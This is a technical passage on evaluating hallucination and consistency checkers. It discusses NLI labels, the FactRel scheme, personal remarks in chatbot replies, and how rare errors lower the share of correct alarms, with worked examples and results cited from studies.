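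Explanations for lay readers can produce many neutral labels. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, reports that an automatic method gave a hallucination rate of 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries written by language models. It suggests that the experts added context to help lay readers, but this explanation is uncertain because the two groups of summaries came from different datasets.

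In question answering, the strict rule can be almost useless for telling false answers from correct ones. Valjakka and colleagues tested an NLI model similar to the T5-11B checker in *TRUE*, using short reference answers as premises. Their figures imply that it rejected 468 of the 499 answers that a human annotator had judged factually correct, and all but 6 of the 401 wrong ones.

An LLM judge can follow a different rule if the prompt spells it out. Valjakka and colleagues first gave GPT-5.4 a prompt that emphasised support from the reference, then one that counted only contradictions and false specific claims as errors. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from 381 to 76, but the wrong answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 84 false alarms with the first prompt and 54 with the second, so the two judges had applied the same instructions differently.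 The drawback of the second prompt is that the judge may have to decide from its own memory whether an addition is true.

Another option is to use more than three labels where harmless additions matter. BEGIN, one of the dialogue datasets in *TRUE*, divides neutral into hallucinations, off-topic responses and generic responses. *TRUE* counts all three as inconsistent, which makes the datasets comparable but loses the distinction between an invented fact and a generic reply.

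### Evidence that falls short of entailment

A source can also make a statement more likely without entailing it. Mor-Lan and Levi (2024), in *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI*, devised a labelling scheme called FactRel to capture this. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* when nobody knows whether the premise *p* is true, and P(h | p) is its probability when *p* is true, the three labels are:

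- support: P(h | p) > P(h)
- undermining: P(h | p) < P(h)
- neutral: P(h | p) = P(h)

Annotators ignored negligible effects. In one pair, the premise quotes someone saying that "you can't run a nightclub" with social distancing, and the hypothesis is that a bar operator plans to reopen "without COVID measures". The premise supports the hypothesis by making the plan more understandable, but doesn't entail it, so the NLI label is neutral.

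Mor-Lan and Levi applied both schemes to pairs of sentences from 211 news articles:

| FactRel label | NLI: entailment | NLI: neutral | NLI: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 48 | 245 | 0 |
| Undermining | 0 | 113 | 67 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1,130 | 0 |

The counts add up to 1,603, although the paper gives the size of the dataset as 1,507. By these counts, 84% of the supporting pairs were not entailments and 63% of the undermining pairs were not contradictions. In about a quarter of the NLI-neutral pairs, the two texts had some factual bearing on each other.

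The two schemes agreed much more often on 500 pairs from MultiNLI, where 68% of supporting pairs were entailments and 98% of undermining pairs were contradictions. The people who wrote hypotheses for MultiNLI, ANLI and MedNLI were given target labels to write for, unlike the journalists who wrote the news sentences. All three datasets may therefore contain too few statements that a source makes likely but not certain.

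FactRel's "support" is much too weak to replace entailment in a consistency checker. In Mor-Lan and Levi's example, a report that Twitter locked Donald Trump's account for 12 hours supports the statement that Facebook locked his account for 24 hours. A summary that turned the first into the second would contain an obvious error. The labels also don't record how strong the support is, so raising a statement's probability from 10% to 20% could count as support.

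The scheme could still help people decide which neutral statements to check first, starting with those the source undermines. An ordinary NLI model isn't well suited to this. One was 72% accurate when Mor-Lan and Levi treated its entailment and contradiction labels as support and undermining, but about 70% of all the pairs were factually neutral. GPT-4 reached 81% with three examples in the prompt.

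### Opinions and personal remarks

An NLI model judges the whole hypothesis, including parts that nobody would expect a source to support. *TRUE* gives the example of a chatbot that says "I've never heard of stamps" before correctly repeating its source's definition of philately as the study of stamps. The ANLI-trained checker and SummaC both seem to have rejected similar replies because of the personal remark.

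Honovich and colleagues found this problem in 10 of the 62 dialogue responses they analysed. The 62 came from examples that at least one of the three best checkers got wrong, so the share among all responses is probably much lower than 16%. They suggest removing non-factual parts before checking the rest.

In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) instead trained the NLI model to ignore such remarks. They wrote a short list of phrases that should not affect the label, added a random one to each ANLI training example, and trained the model on both versions with the same label. The model learned, for instance, that adding "yes, i love american pancakes" shouldn't change the label for a claim about whether those pancakes resemble Scotch ones.

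Steen and colleagues tested whether the method worked for the intended reason by measuring how strongly the word "I" correlated with the checkers' scores. On one dialogue dataset, the correlation was −0.40 for the T5-11B checker trained on ANLI, so it tended to give replies containing "I" lower scores. The correlation with human labels was only −0.03. Their final model's correlation was −0.19, so the bias was smaller but still present.

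The final model also subtracted the contradiction probability from the entailment probability and averaged 15 runs with different parts of the network switched off. Its average ROC AUC on nine datasets in *TRUE* was 83.2, compared with 81.5 for T5-11B, which is about 30 times larger.

Subtracting the contradiction probability helped because most consistent texts with low entailment scores were neutral, while nearly all the texts labelled as contradictions were inconsistent. This change alone raised the average by 1.9 points. Almost all of the improvement came from two dialogue datasets, which gained 9.1 and 6.5 points, while the other seven gained only 0.2 points on average. This helps explain why Glover and colleagues found no benefit from the same formula on news summaries, which rarely contain personal remarks.

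Advice and questions cause similar problems. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested checkers on chatbots that give legal information, whose replies often include suggestions and common-sense remarks such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines". Only 28% to 31% of the errors flagged by two existing checkers were real. A new system that first filters out such content raised this to about 55%. With Llama 3.1, it caught 81% of the real errors, while the older checkers caught 97% to 98%. With GPT-4o-mini, it caught 94%.

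A filter has to separate remarks from facts within the same sentence. "I think the usual dose is 50 mg" makes a factual claim about the dose, which the checker should still test even though the sentence is phrased as an opinion. If the filter deleted every sentence containing "I", a wrong dose would go unchecked.

### When errors are rare

Two-thirds of the pairs in the ANLI and MedNLI test sets are not entailed, while real generated text usually has far fewer unsupported statements. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied machine-written clinical notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.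 The rate depends heavily on the system and the definition of hallucination, though, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies of medical summaries.

Suppose that 5% of statements are unsupported and a checker is right 85% of the time on both supported and unsupported ones. Out of 1,000 statements:

- 50 are unsupported, and the checker flags 42.5 of them on average.
- 950 are supported, and the checker wrongly flags 142.5 of them.

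The checker raises 185 alarms, of which only 42.5, or about 23%, are correct. A reviewer would have to read more than four flagged statements, on average, to find one real error.

In general, if π is the share of statements that are unsupported, *r* the share of these that the checker catches and *f* the share of supported statements that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

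The same checker gives very different results as π changes:

| Unsupported statements | Alarms that are correct | Accepted statements that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7%, as in ANLI and MedNLI | 92% | 26% |
| 50% | 85% | 15% |
| 20% | 59% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.9% |
| 1.47% | 8% | 0.3% |

At 5%, the checker is still useful for screening, because a statement that passes is much less likely to be unsupported than one chosen at random. But the statements it flags need to be checked again, because deleting them all automatically would remove more than three supported statements for each unsupported one.

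Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since a program that accepts everything would score 95% here and appear to beat the checker's 85%. ROC AUC doesn't reveal it either because, unlike the share of alarms that are correct, it doesn't depend on how common errors are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces this difference to earlier work on evaluating classifiers.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms is often the best way to raise the share of alarms that are correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that look for invented citations, explains that this share depends on the ratio of *r* to *f*. If 5% of statements are unsupported, *r* must be 19 times *f* for half the alarms to be correct. The checker above has a ratio of less than 6. To reach 19 while still catching 85% of errors, it would have to cut the share of supported statements it wrongly flags from 15% to 4.5%.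 In *HALLMARK*, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's alarms would be correct if 2% of citations were invented.

In the FactEHR experiment, GPT-4o missed about 35% of unsupported statements but wrongly rejected only 3.9% of supported ones. If those rates held in text where 5% of statements were unsupported, about 47% of the statements it flagged would be unsupported, twice the share for the 85% checker.

*HalluPeer* (2026) gives a real example from 1,161 scientific peer reviews, 20 of which experts had found to contain hallucinations. A language model trained for the task flagged 272 reviews, including all 20, so about 7% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about three others, so about 85% of its flags were correct. Both detection rates are uncertain because only 20 reviews contained hallucinations. An editor who needs to catch every hallucinated review might still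 prefer the first model, because reading 272 reviews is much less work than reading 1,161.

A second checker can reduce the false alarms from the first. Suppose it judges only the 185 flagged statements, is also right 85% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the first. It would keep about 36 of the 42.5 correct alarms and about 21 of the 142.5 false ones, so 63% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The pair would catch only 72% of the unsupported statements, down from 85%. The gain would be smaller if both checkers tended to reject the same medical inferences and personal remarks, as two NLI models trained on similar data probably would.
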